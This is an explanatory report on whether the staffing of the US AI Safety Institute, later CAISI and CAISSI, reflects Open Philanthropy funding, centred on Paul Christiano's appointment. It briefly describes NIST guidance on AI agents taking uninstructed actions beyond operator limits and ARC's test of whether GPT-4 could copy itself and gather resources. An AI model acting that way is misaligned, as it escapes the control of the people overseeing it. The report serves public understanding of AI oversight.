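# Does the Staffing of the US AI Safety Institute Reflect Philanthropic Funding of AI Safety Policy Work?

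## What is the institute, who are the funders, and what exactly is in dispute?

The US AI Safety Institute is a small federal office that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on making them secure. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Critics say its staff and priorities came from a network that depends on money from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Defenders say the foundation paid to train experts in a field that had very few, and that the government then made its own choice.

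### A testing office without powers

NIST is a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and publishes technical standards, including a cybersecurity framework. NIST does not regulate industry, but many companies follow the framework because customers, contracts or other agencies expect them to.

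NIST took up AI as a measurement problem. In October 2023 the White House issued an executive order whose first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, which required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". NIST announced the institute the following month. AGORA, a public catalogue of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, but the institute outlasted it.

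Most of the institute's work is on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's current tasks, beginning with voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with AI developers. Under those agreements, the institute runs unclassified evaluations of what a model can do in areas that bear on national security, chiefly cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and NIST has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. NIST has also published a test that the institute and its British counterpart ran jointly on a model before its release.

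The guidance is just as voluntary. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the institute wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. Its ten practices fall into five stages, from technical controls before an incident to public disclosure afterwards. One of the practices is to notify the government, but a company that chose not to would not break any of the institute's rules.

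Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put the position bluntly in May 2025, in remarks that ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduced: "we're not going to regulate it." A year later Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to the institute. Its main example was the government's decision in 2026 to put export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The institute seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and the results seem to have had little effect on the decision. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, so it is not a disinterested witness on anything to do with the institute. This particular finding is hardly flattering to the idea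 that the foundation's friends run AI policy.)

The institute's lack of powers limits what a group could gain by capturing it. People who worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve a private group that it should oversee or be independent of, usually have in mind an agency that grants licences or imposes fines. A group that captured this institute would gain some influence over which dangers the government measures and how it describes them, which is valuable but much less than control of the rules.

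### Three names

The institute's name first changed in 2025. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word "safety" in the name, along with a draft press release that left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. A few days later, Lutnick announced a name that dropped the word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a notice from an advocacy group, dates the announcement to a Tuesday, which was 3 June. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

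The second change is harder to date because the surviving evidence consists of documents that use the new name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST's general web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), dates from 2017 but is marked as modified on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and it appeared on the guidance about AI incidents four days later. The renaming almost certainly happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026, probably near the start of that period. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some other agencies still writing "AI" in December.

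The office's formal remit changed very little with the second renaming. The task list NIST now publishes matches the Department of Commerce's 2025 list, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Whether the institute's priorities changed with its politics has to be judged from its work, because the names are a poor guide.

### Money and headcount

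The institute began with almost no money of its own. In February 2024, six House members from both parties asked for $10 million to set it up. According to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), the money would pay for experts in model evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), a joint research centre, and a consortium of outside organisations. In March, Congress agreed to provide up to $10 million.

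The budget has barely grown since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, gives the allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute receives. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the institute is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the $15 million total, so both accounts imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. One bill before Congress would raise the American figure to $20 million, and the draft of another would authorise $100 million.

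Public accounts mostly describe the staff without giving a headcount. By April 2024 the Department of Commerce had named seven people to the leadership. The Associated Press calls the whole division "tiny", and Transformer says only that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. By autumn 2026 the institute had no permanent director, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

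Because the institute is small, a few people with the same background can shape its culture. Percentages can also mislead. In an office of twenty, each person is five per cent of the staff, and one departure can reduce a group's share from a quarter to about a fifth.

### Open Philanthropy and its reasons

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell began working with Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna had set up to give away most of their fortune. The joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became a separate organisation in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

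The foundation's way of choosing causes comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Effective altruists ask how large a problem is, how few other people are working on it and how far extra money would go. At first they focused mostly on malaria and extreme poverty, and Open Philanthropy still spends heavily on global health. But the same questions led part of the movement to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. Many AI researchers think that is far too high. The case for spending doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even at one in a thousand the expected loss would be enormous, and in the mid-2010s hardly anyone was funding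 work to reduce it. The case is much weaker if the probability is effectively zero or if donations can't change it, and many of the movement's critics believe one or the other.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2016 essay that AI should be a priority. He thought there was at least a ten per cent chance that, within twenty years, AI would transform the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy funded technical research first. It later funded policy work, reasoning that governments would one day have to make decisions about AI and would need people who understood it. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

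The foundation paid for people rather than campaigning for particular laws partly because it did not claim to know which laws would be good. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, explained the approach in 2020 with an example from the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union broke up, Congress quickly passed a programme to secure its nuclear weapons, and experts whom foundations had supported for years were ready and helped to shape it. This thinking is still current at the foundation. Transformer quotes a legal researcher who expects AI legislation to come in short bursts after long lulls, and who took the idea from Caleb Watney, Coefficient Giving's managing director of public policy.

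Open Philanthropy hoped its money would have an effect inside government by raising policy capacity, the number and skill of people able to do policy work on AI. The dispute is over whether and how it did so at one office in NIST.

### Four meanings of "staffing reflects funding"

People in this dispute often slide between four different claims. They need different evidence, and it helps to give each a name.

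The salary claim is that donors paid people while they worked at the institute. It is the easiest claim to settle because pay is recorded in documents such as personnel agreements, financial disclosures, and grants whose terms cover someone's wages. It is also plausible, since a 1970 law lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies and continue paying them. But the claim has to be made about specific people on specific dates. If the federal government paid someone's whole salary at the institute, the claim is false for that person, regardless of any grants they received earlier.

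The career claim is that donors paid for an earlier stage of the person's working life, through a fellowship, a scholarship or a job at a grantee (an organisation that had received the foundation's money). To test it, one compares the person's CV with the dates and amounts in grant records. A grant that reached a think tank after the person had left is no evidence of how they were trained, and a grant that covered three per cent of a university centre's budget is very weak evidence. A stronger version of the claim is that the person would never have entered the field without the money. This may be true of many people, but it is very hard to document for any one of them.

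The serious accusation is the selection claim, that donors influenced whom the government chose. Good evidence for it would be a donor's recommendation that officials acted on, a hiring official who depended on the donor, or a job description written to fit a favoured candidate. A count of staff with ties to the foundation is not good evidence by itself. Suppose that 100 people in the country are qualified to test frontier models, and that 60 of them once worked for a grantee. An office that hired 20 of the 100 by lottery would expect 12 with ties, but could easily get anywhere from 8 to 16 by chance. An investigator who found 14 would therefore have learned nothing about influence. In an office this small, only a very lopsided count would be informative, and only if someone had first worked out how many of the qualified people had ties. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from letters, hiring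 files and testimony.

The last claim, common judgement, is that the donors and the government independently favoured the same people. Few people have ever measured whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, so a foundation and a federal agency may well arrive at the same short list. If so, the institute should also have hired people with the same skills and no link to the foundation, companies and foreign governments should have competed for the same candidates, and similar hiring should have continued under an administration with no obligation to the foundation.

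Common judgement is hard to establish because the judgements must have been reached independently. If officials came to think that biological and cyber risks were the ones to measure because they had read research the foundation paid for, they would have chosen freely, but by criteria the donor had helped to supply. Checking for this means tracing where the criteria came from, which concerns the institute's agenda as much as its staff.

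The career claim can be true while the salary and selection claims are both false. For example, a researcher might join a nonprofit in 2021 in a job funded by Open Philanthropy and spend three years there learning to test models. In 2024 NIST might advertise a post, rank the applicants by experience, hire her and pay her from its appropriation, without anyone at Open Philanthropy knowing of the vacancy. Her NIST salary would be entirely public money and no donor would have influenced her selection, but a donor would have paid for the experience that got her the job.

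The foundation would still have had an effect in such a case, because without its grants NIST would have been choosing from a shorter or different list of candidates. Proving the career claim shows only that effect, and the claim can be true even if the salary claim is false.

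## Who led and staffed the institute, and how many had ties to funders?

Two of the institute's first seven leaders, Paul Christiano and Rob Reich, had documented links to Open Philanthropy or to organisations close to it. There is no public evidence that a donor paid any of the seven while they worked at the institute. Outsiders can identify too few of the staff below the leadership to calculate a meaningful percentage with such links.

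### The seven leaders

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, first appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, 7 February 2024). She appointed five more leaders in April (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

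The table grades each person's ties to Open Philanthropy. A direct tie means the foundation or one of its own fellowships paid the person. An organisational tie means the person worked for a grantee, and a social tie means only that they were in the same social circles. "Unknown" means biographies and disclosures showed no tie, though one may still exist.

| Person | Role at the institute | Previous post | Tie found | Grade |
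|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Special assistant to the president for economic policy | None | Unknown |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Associate director for emerging technologies in a NIST laboratory | None | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Head of the Alignment Research Center | Ran a grantee; had advised Open Philanthropy | Organisational, possibly direct |
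| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Director of an AI division at the University of Southern California | None beyond his university | Unknown |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Deputy chief operating officer, Economic Development Administration | None | Unknown |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Professor of political science, Stanford | Sat on GiveWell's board, 2013 to 2019 | Organisational |
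| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | Deputy director, National AI Initiative Office, White House | None beyond a university post | Unknown |

That makes two organisational ties, five unknowns, no purely social ties and no confirmed direct ones.

More of this group came from the federal government than from any other employer. Kelly, Tabassi, Campbell and Latonero all came straight from federal jobs. Kelly had helped to write the domestic parts of the executive order that the institute was about to carry out, according to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), and before that she worked at a financial start-up that Capital One bought. Tabassi joined NIST in 1999, twelve years before GiveWell began working with Good Ventures. Campbell, a lawyer, had managed internal operations for 300 staff elsewhere in the Department of Commerce. Latonero had already worked at NIST on its AI Risk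 Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Russell, a social anthropologist, came from a university but had spent more than a decade running research programmes for the research arms of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. So far there is no evidence that donors paid for an earlier stage of any of these five people's careers.

Christiano is the obvious exception, and the main dispute about the institute's staffing was over his appointment. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that has received Open Philanthropy grants, and started the model-testing work that later became a separate organisation, METR. According to *Paul Christiano*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, he now runs the centre again while advising the institute. Open Philanthropy also disclosed in 2017 that he was one of its technical advisers. If the foundation paid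 him for the advice, his tie is direct and the "organisational" grade is too low.

A head count also wrongly gives Christiano's post the same weight as Campbell's. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for dangers to national security, while hers was to run the office. For judging whether the foundation's way of thinking reached the institute's technical work, a single tie in his post is more informative than several among the administrators would be.

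### Reich, the scholar of philanthropy

Reich is a political philosopher who studies philanthropy. He co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, and his best-known book is *Just Giving: Why Philanthropy is Failing Democracy and How It Can Do Better* (Milken Institute, *Rob Reich*). So the institute, whose critics think its staffing reflects donors' power, had hired a prominent academic critic of that power.

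He was also unusually close to the people who built Open Philanthropy. *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, since updated), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists him as a member of its board from December 2013 to April 2019. Cari Tuna also sat on the board and had earlier advised his Stanford centre. Alexander Berger, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy, had been his student and was a friend. GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* lists him alongside Holden Karnofsky, another future head of the foundation.

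For more than half of Reich's term on GiveWell's board, Open Philanthropy was a project inside GiveWell. In his resignation letter, Reich (2019) described how GiveWell "incubated the Open Philanthropy Project" and how hard the board had worked on the separation. The three grades fit this history badly. Reich was a volunteer director of GiveWell and never on its staff. But a director has legal duties, which make the tie stronger than having friends in common, so "organisational" seems the better label. Someone who counts only paid work would choose "social" instead.

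In the letter, Reich complained that GiveWell's leaders did not take the board's oversight seriously enough, and that meetings were too often "the performance of meeting legal obligations". He also thought it a mistake to shrink the board. But he called it a privilege to have watched effective altruism "spread in influence". He may have got his GiveWell seat more through his academic field than through any movement. Lucy Bernholz, who edited a book with him according to the website of Stanford PACS, his centre, was also a GiveWell director. Reich had been off the board for five years when he joined the institute, where his job was to deal with civil society organisations, not to test models.

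### Staff below the leadership

There is almost no public record of the institute's staff below the top seven. At a meeting in June 2024, Tabassi (2024) presented slides, *AI Innovation Lab*, naming 18 people on two AI teams in a separate part of NIST and labelling most of them as federal employees, associates or students. Kelly presented the institute at the same meeting. In her slides, she promised "top-notch talent, drawn from frontier labs, academia, and government" but named only herself.

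The institute's publications and NIST's staff pages are little help in identifying who works there. Reports on the models the institute tested in 2024 generally carry its name instead of individual authors' names. The institute reports directly to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, so its staff might appear on the page for NIST's *Director's Office*. In November 2026 that page listed 41 people: 35 federal employees, five associates and one person with no label. It doesn't show which of them, if any, work for the institute, and none of the seven leaders from 2024 is listed. The careers page describes six small teams, from cyber to chemistry and biology, without naming any members.

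Press reports and personal profiles yield two people for the period up to early 2025.

Conrad Stosz, the head of policy, had been director of AI at the White House budget office. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that he joined the institute on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and became a permanent employee in August. Its report mentions no tie to a funder, so he counts as unknown. He is a fifth senior figure who came from inside the government.

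The second person was an intern in the summer of 2024. The evidence is a copy of a LinkedIn profile on a site called Icebreaker Labs, which is a weak source. It shows a fellowship of about two months at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that has received Open Philanthropy money, then the internship from May to August, and then a fellowship at the RAND Corporation, another grantee, from November. Only the Constellation fellowship could have helped the intern get to NIST, because the RAND one came afterwards. On this evidence the tie is organisational. (A technical staff member also turns up in IFP's *Jason Liang*, a biography from a think tank, but he probably joined after 2024.)

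Outsiders can identify two people below the leadership but can't tell what fraction of the staff they made up, because NIST seems never to have published a headcount for those years.

Fellowship programmes might have filled the gap, but they describe their placements too loosely. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose first funder was Open Philanthropy, trains people in technology policy and places them in government. Binghamton University's recruitment notice for the programme, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists the Department of Commerce among past hosts. So does the Washington Examiner's critical account, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But Commerce has many bureaus, and the one placement there that the Examiner describes was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which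 handles export controls and is separate from NIST.

TechCongress, a nonprofit that normally sends technologists to work in Congress, advertised a one-off AI Safety Fellowship in federal agencies in 2024. Commerce was a possible host, and the jobs were to be in Washington or San Francisco, the two cities where the institute has offices. The listed duties included informing the automated evaluations that engineers were building. These details strongly suggest that someone had the institute in mind. But the only fellow whose placement is easy to find, in TechCongress' *Trishala Chaudhary*, went to the Department of Energy, and the advertisement doesn't say who paid for the programme. A donor-funded fellow may well have worked at the institute in this period, but these lists can't establish that one did.

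### The count under different definitions

The share of staff with ties depends mostly on what counts as a tie. The next table applies five definitions to the same nine people (the seven leaders, Stosz and the intern). Each row includes everyone in the rows above it, and every figure is a minimum.

| Definition of a tie | Leaders (of 7) | All identified (of 9) | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
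| Strict: a funder paid the person's salary at the institute | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| Middle, narrow: a post at a nonprofit that had the funder's grants | 1 (14%) | 2 (22%) | Christiano, the intern |
| Middle, with board seats | 2 (29%) | 3 (33%) | Reich |
| Middle, with any job at a university that had a grant | 4 (57%) | 5 (56%) | Russell, Latonero |
| Loose: any association, including place of study | 5 (71%) | 6 (67%) | Kelly |

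The zero in the strict row means that there is no documented case. There is also some evidence that the government paid the institute's staff. NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024) lists Christiano with "(Fed)" after his name, NIST's label for a federal employee, so the most disputed appointee was a government employee. For the unnamed staff, the best evidence comes from February 2025, when NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the institute as "gutted" by the cuts. Federal probation applies only to federal employees and usually lasts a year or two, so a large part of the staff must have been recent hires on the government's payroll.

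It is less clear who paid two of the leaders. Reich was on "public service leave" from Stanford, and the Department of Commerce still described Russell in the present tense as a director at the University of Southern California. Under the 1970 law on lending staff to agencies, either university could have kept paying its employee. Even then, a donor would have funded the salary only if a grant to the university covered it.

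Not everyone who works at NIST holds a federal job. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a later recruitment page, offered guest researcher arrangements alongside federal hiring. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* put NIST as a whole at 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, so roughly half the people working there are not counted as employees. If the institute had a similar mix, some of its staff were paid from outside NIST.

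NIST's staff labels don't show where else a person works. Chloe Autio, a consultant who worked with a part of NIST outside the institute, is listed as an "Associate" in NIST's *Speaker Biographies* (2024) and as "Ctr", presumably for contractor, in its *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff*. In 2024 her own firm was advising large AI companies as well as the government.

The middle count is the most open to dispute. Latonero was once a research professor at Georgetown University, as ExecutiveGov reported when he first joined NIST. Georgetown houses the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was started with Open Philanthropy's money, so taken literally, he worked for a grantee. But Georgetown has thousands of employees, and nothing in his biographies connects him with the centre. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI research at Stanford and the University of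 Southern California, so the same reading would count Russell on equally weak evidence. It seems more sensible to count no ties looser than board seats, which gives two leaders out of seven.

The loose count is close to worthless as evidence. Kelly qualifies because she took a master's degree in social policy at Oxford, where Open Philanthropy supported the Future of Humanity Institute. An even looser definition could count speaking at the same event, as Reich and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, did at a NIST symposium in September 2024. All seven leaders worked with Christiano, so counting that as a tie would raise the figure to 100 per cent.

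### Why the counts can mislead

The Department of Commerce's official biographies omit Reich's tie to GiveWell, which was public on GiveWell's website and in the tax filings that list its directors. They also omit that Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Since the biographies left out the ties of both leaders known to have them, they could also have left out ties for some of the other five. A small research grant or a few months of consulting would be even easier to miss. This is the main reason the table lists "unknown" rather than "none".

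Another bias works in the opposite direction. People who pass through fellowships and think tanks have web profiles that list them, while an engineer who came to the institute from a software company probably has no such profile. The intern and Liang were both found through such profiles. Below the leadership, the people who are easiest to find are therefore also the most likely to have ties, so the share with ties will probably be higher among them than among all the staff.

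The longer someone's career, the more likely they are to have a tie to a funder by chance. Suppose that 15 per cent of the institutions where AI policy people study or work have had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and treat each line on a CV as an independent draw. Someone with two institutions on their CV would have a 28 per cent chance of at least one tie (1 − 0.85² = 0.28). Latonero's published biographies name about eight, counting the places where he studied, which would give him a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁸ = 0.73). The 15 per cent is invented, and real careers are not random draws, but people who list more institutions would still tend to have more ties. A loose count therefore partly measures how long people have worked and how much of their career they have documented.

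The sensible count, two leaders out of seven, is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of qualified people had ties. If 30 per cent of the plausible candidates had ties, an appointment process that ignored them would still produce two or more tied leaders about 67 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent did, it would happen about 4 per cent of the time, and two out of seven would look suspicious. Nobody appears to have measured the true rate, which must have varied a great deal from post to post. Many people with Christiano's experience of testing models had worked for grantees, since Open Philanthropy was paying for much of that work when few others would, but hardly any candidates for chief operating officer would have. It would be more informative to compare Christiano with the other people NIST could have hired to run its tests than to average across posts.

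Too few staff have been identified to estimate what share of the whole office had organisational ties. A hypothetical staff of 30 at the end of 2024 shows how wide the range could be. Three of the nine identified people had such ties. If no one else did, the share would be 10 per cent. If all 21 unidentified people did, it would be 80 per cent, and higher still if any of the six unknowns among the nine did too. Public documents don't rule out any share in this range, so a critic and a defender could each choose a different figure.

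NIST could quickly narrow the range. For the strict count, it would only need to release the employer and source of pay for everyone who worked at the institute, without their names. The middle count would take more work and require names, because someone would have to compare each person's career with the dates of the foundation's grants.

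## Was Paul Christiano's appointment the work of a funder's network?

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy or any other donor proposed Christiano for the job or pressed the government to hire him. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is the only person named in any report as the source of the choice. Still, Christiano was closer to Open Philanthropy than anyone else known to have worked at the institute in 2024.

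### His career and his ties to the foundation

Christiano is a computer scientist who led alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026)). There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people pick the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. The method became a standard step in building chatbots, and Christiano was well known for it before he ran a nonprofit.

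In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did mostly theoretical work but also had a model-testing team that later became METR. In early 2023 the team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it was not effective at either.

Open Philanthropy funded both of these employers. Its *OpenAI* (2017) records a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years from March 2017. The foundation gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records a further $1.25 million over two years from November 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists no other grants to ARC, so the total is about $1.5 million. All three grants were for general support, so ARC could spend its grants on testing models as well as on theory.

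Christiano's personal ties to the foundation were closer than the grants suggest. In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was an adviser and that he lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, and another adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, worked on AI at Open Philanthropy and had a leading role in its AI grants around the time of his appointment. Open Philanthropy requires staff who handle grants to disclose partners, relatives and close friends whose interests might conflict with their work, but that rule applies to the foundation's own decisions, not to federal hiring.

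Despite these ties, Christiano probably shaped the foundation's view of AI at least as much as its money shaped his career. In explaining the OpenAI grant, the foundation wrote that it had judged OpenAI one of the two most suitable AI developers to work with, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and Christiano was one of those advisers.

### The reported revolt

In March 2024, before the government had announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. It cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation" but did not name them. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and its offshoot longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that the department had rushed him through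 the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. VentureBeat added that the choice was "said to come directly" from Raimondo, but did not make clear who had said so.

The article didn't really support its headline that NIST staffers were in revolt. Sceptical readers pointed out that it gave no number of people threatening to resign, so there could have been as few as two. It also left open whether the sources worked at NIST, though a reporter might well do that to protect a source. And if nobody had known about the appointment until that day, the threats were only hours old, and people often say they will quit when they first hear bad news.

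VentureBeat seems to have revised the article after publishing it. An unofficial repost, Kowatek's *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment of ‘effective altruist’ AI researcher*, preserves an earlier version. The later version adds a description of the position as "non-political" and a policy expert's remark that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work. Both versions make the same claim about resignations.

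The sources were right about the appointment itself, which Raimondo announced on 16 April (Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024)), so they evidently had some access to events inside the department. The Department of Commerce press release also fits their account of Raimondo's role, since it quotes her saying of the new leaders that "we've selected these individuals, who are the best in their fields".

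No NIST employee is publicly known to have resigned over Christiano's appointment, and nobody seems to have confirmed on the record that staff threatened to resign. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment, but its article included no reply from any of them. Some people at NIST probably did object strongly, but there is no good evidence that many did.

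### Was he suited to a measurement agency?

The case against Christiano started from his views. In 2023, a podcast host asked him how likely it was that AI would end in doom, and his answer included the words "50/50 chance", which SiliconANGLE (2024) mentioned when reporting his appointment. Critics of effective altruism also argue that focusing on future catastrophes takes attention away from harms people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation. NIST's reputation depends on producing measurements that people can accept even when they disagree about policy. An official who expects disaster might choose tests that are likely to find danger, or read an ambiguous result as alarming.

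This worry is reasonable, but it applies to some parts of the job more than others. Another laboratory can run the same test to check whether a model can carry out a given cyberattack. Christiano was also supposed to contribute guidance on reducing risks, where a person's general outlook matters more because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The GPT-4 test is some evidence in his favour, since a team he had started looked for a frightening ability and reported that the model largely lacked it.

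In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published in September 2026, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. They are not directly comparable with the podcast remark, which set no such time limit, but they are still far higher than many AI researchers would accept.

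The case for Christiano was mainly that very few people in early 2024 had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and he had started one of the leading groups that did. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks President Biden's executive order had given the institute, which included work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That probably overstates his qualifications, since his degrees are in mathematics and computer science and his experience was in testing models. He would have needed chemists and biologists to tell him which answers were dangerous. But the institute could hire those specialists more easily than it could find another person with his record in testing.

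Kaushik also defended the speed of the hiring, writing on X that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon" because the order's deadlines were tight. But he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the agency was going to lose its best scientists over the appointment.

Some of Christiano's admirers had doubts about NIST. In *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant welcomed the choice but thought the agency a poor home for the work, because its standards usually rest on well-established science and the science of testing AI for danger was far from established. Another argued that past attempts to define units of risk had gone badly, citing the biosafety levels that laboratories use when they handle pathogens,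 though others disputed that example at length. A third suggested that groups like METR could invent the tests and NIST could turn the good ones into explicit standards. Someone else replied that the executive order had already given NIST the job, so the useful question was how to help it succeed.

The NIST staff in VentureBeat's story and these forum users saw much the same mismatch from opposite sides. It would have existed whoever got the job, because it came from asking a measurement agency to measure something nobody yet knew how to measure well. An appointee with no links to effective altruism would have avoided the objection to Christiano's associations, but would still have had to invent many of the tests.

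Christiano's staying on after the change of government is some further evidence of his competence. The OpenAI Foundation described his government service as spanning two administrations, and in September 2026 he was still a senior technical adviser at the institute. The Trump administration had no obvious reason to do Open Philanthropy a favour. Keeping an adviser takes less conviction than hiring a head of safety, but it suggests that people outside Open Philanthropy's circle also valued his abilities.

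### Conflicts of interest

The known steps to deal with Christiano's conflicts of interest all concern AI companies. In 2023 Anthropic's board chose him as one of the five initial trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", meaning they were not supposed to gain if the company did well. He gave up the position in April 2024 to join the institute, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post.

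In 2026, a reader questioned Christiano about his ties to OpenAI under the forum version of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He replied that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST, but had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage it. He disagreed with the legal and practical analysis of the agreement that the reader had relied on. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise in May 2024, about a month after his appointment. During his first weeks in charge of testing frontier models, he may therefore have been bound not to criticise one of the main companies that make them.

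The clearest recusal came more than two years later, when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself at the institute from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which removed him from the work the government had originally hired him to do. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation, though it wrongly described Christiano as the agency's former head.

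No recusal covering Open Philanthropy or its grantees has become public, though one may exist in NIST's files. A recusal would have mattered if, for example, the institute had been deciding whether to give METR a contract.

### Did a donor press for him?

The foundation openly sought influence when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. In return for $30 million, OpenAI gave Karnofsky a seat on its board. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, the kind of work Christiano led there. By contrast, the foundation had no seat at the AI Safety Institute, and no published grant, letter or email links it to Christiano's appointment.

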